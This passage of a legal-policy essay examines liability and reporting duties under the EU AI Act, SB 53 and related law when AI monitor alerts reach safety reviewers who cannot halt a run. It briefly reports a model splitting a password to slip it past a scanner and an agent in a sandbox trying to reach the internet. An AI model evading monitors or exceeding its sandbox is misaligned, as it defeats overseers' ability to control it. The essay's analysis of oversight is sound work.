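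Two of the directive's rules make alerts especially important. Under Article 11, a manufacturer remains liable for a defect caused by the lack of a software update needed to keep the product safe, if the update was within its control. Unanswered alerts could show that the developer had good reason to issue an update. Under Articles 9 and 10, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant has a plausible case, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses, though the company can try to rebut this presumption. The directive makes manufacturers and certain other businesses liable, not the employees who read their alerts.

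### What the AI statutes require

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, comes closest to forbidding a company from relying on an overseer without authority. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that overseers can, where appropriate, notice anomalies, reject or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the organisation has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the developer and the authorities.

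Article 73 requires the developer to report a serious incident, normally no later than 15 days after the developer, or in some cases the user organisation, becomes aware of it. The limit is ten days if someone has died and two days if critical infrastructure has been seriously disrupted. The article does not specify which employee's awareness counts, so a company would be wise to assume that the period starts when an employee with view-only access opens the alert.

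Most of these rules do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties in Articles 14 and 26 until 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as hiring, lending and policing, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. In practice, the postponement appears to affect Article 73 too, since only developers of high-risk systems have to report under it.

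Even then, the requirement of authority may not help the safety reviewer. A general agent that writes code in a company's own sandbox is probably not high-risk under the Act, which also exempts most testing and development before a system reaches the market. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, but it does not require them to give anyone in particular the power to halt a run.

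Chiodo and colleagues criticise the Act for taking too little account of the different ways a person can be involved in an AI system. They want lawmakers to recognise that many failures are outside that person's control, so that the law does not encourage scapegoating. Article 26 partly does this by making the organisation responsible for choosing an overseer with authority. But a company could comply by appointing one such overseer for each system and still send alerts to twenty other people without authority.

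Since May 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has restricted fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* explains that regulators do not accept a token human review as a way around this restriction. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to judge it. An organisation therefore can't turn an automated loan rejection into a human decision by showing it to somebody who can't overrule it.

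California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of frontier models, which it defines by the amount of computing used to train them. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

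The definition of an incident is narrow. A loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's model that split a password to get it past a scanner might meet the requirement about evading controls but not the one about catastrophic risk. The agent in the reviewer's sandbox probably wouldn't count either, if it only tried to reach the internet.

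### Whether a right to report replaces decision rights

SB 53 also bars frontier developers from punishing employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting certain dangers or violations. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the Act. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their managers, or a colleague in a similar role with the power to investigate or correct the problem.

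Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must update the person who made the report monthly on the investigation, and generally share reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter.

This gives a safety reviewer something like a right to escalate, with a guaranteed answer. But a monthly update is of little use when the agent has been running for 40 minutes. The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, is no faster. It gives an organisation seven days to acknowledge an internal report and up to three months after that to provide feedback.

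SB 53 also sets a high threshold for protection. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. A planned school shooting would usually fall below that, however certain the reviewers were. The act does not protect reports to local or foreign police either. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, covers reports to any government or law enforcement agency, but the employee must reasonably believe that somebody has broken a law or regulation.

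SB 53 does not protect everyone who sees alerts. An engineer who is copied on alerts but is not responsible for managing these risks may not qualify. Embedded evaluators such as METR's staff are not employees of the company they assess, so they have to rely on their contracts for protection.

A protected right to report is therefore a poor substitute for the power to stop a run, but it can help change a policy. If managers have dismissed the same kind of serious alert for three months, a reviewer who could halt one run couldn't change that policy, but a regulator who received a report might. Protection also makes it more realistic to count on people who can see alerts but not act on them as witnesses.

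Giving the reviewer a legal right to tell the attorney general may also expose her to blame, because people may ask after an accident why she didn't use it. The SEC's advice to someone in Feuerstein's position was to think about going to regulators if management does nothing, and people can easily begin to treat such an option as a duty. SB 53 permits employees to report but does not require them to, and companies should make that clear to their reviewers.

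### Whether withholding alerts is legally safer

A cautious company lawyer might advise sending alerts to as few people as possible. Each extra reader is someone whose knowledge a court could attribute to the company, who might become a whistleblower, and whose messages plaintiffs can demand to see. If a reviewer wrote "somebody has to stop this" in an email and nobody did, that email would be powerful evidence against the company.

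Courts may treat a company as knowing about a danger even if it keeps the alerts from its staff, contrary to the assumption behind the advice. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court applied the doctrine of *wilful blindness*, which treats a defendant as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. A company that ran a monitor, expected it to find serious misbehaviour and arranged for nobody to read the results could face the same argument.

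Sending every alert to the legal department would not hide them either. The Supreme Court held in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981) that a company's confidential communications with its lawyers can be privileged, but that the underlying facts are not. The monitor's log would still record what it flagged and when.

| Defendant | Alert shown to someone powerless | Alert ignored | Alert withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
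| Overseer | Usually no duty from knowledge alone (Restatement, 1965); no supervisory charge for a purely advisory compliance chief (FINRA, 2022) | Sanctions for those with enough influence to count as supervisors (SEC, 1992) | Prosecution of a driver who had controls but no timely alert (Tempe, plea in 2023) |
| Organisation using the system | The company may count as knowing (Restatement, 2006); possible breach of AI Act Article 26 from December 2027 | Negligence; a red-flags claim in Delaware; a duty to protect, so far only for therapists and similar relationships (*Tarasoff*, 1976) | A Delaware claim for having no reporting system; wilful blindness (2011) |
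| Developer | The warning may be inadequate if its recipient cannot act (Restatement, 1998) | Penalties for late incident reports (SB 53, 2026); liability for a missing safety update (EU directive, December 2026) | Failure to warn; a presumed defect if the developer refuses to disclose evidence (EU directive, December 2026) |

None of these rules or cases concerned an AI monitor's alert to a person without decision rights, and a court would have to extend most of them to cover one. They suggest that the legal risk of withholding an alert depends on who does not receive it. Leaving the reviewer off the list adds little risk if the research team has the alert, because the company then already knows about it. If the team does not have it, the company has left the danger in place and will struggle to explain why.

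A second reader's evidence may even help a company. If she can testify that the team received the alert within two minutes, considered it properly and had a sensible reason to let the run continue, she helps defend a decision that turned out badly. A good record of what the decider did protects the company better than withholding the alert from others.

The cautious lawyer has a stronger case for not running the monitor at all. SB 53's deadlines start when a developer *discovers* an incident, and the Digital Services Act's duty to inform the police starts when a provider becomes *aware* of something. A company without a monitor may never discover or become aware of anything, and it would be hard to accuse of wilful blindness if it had no particular reason for suspicion. The AI Act will partly correct this incentive, because Article 26 requires organisations to monitor the high-risk systems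 they use and keep the automatic logs for at least six months. Until December 2027, and even after that for most agents that companies run internally, a company that monitors carefully may take on legal duties that a less careful competitor avoids.
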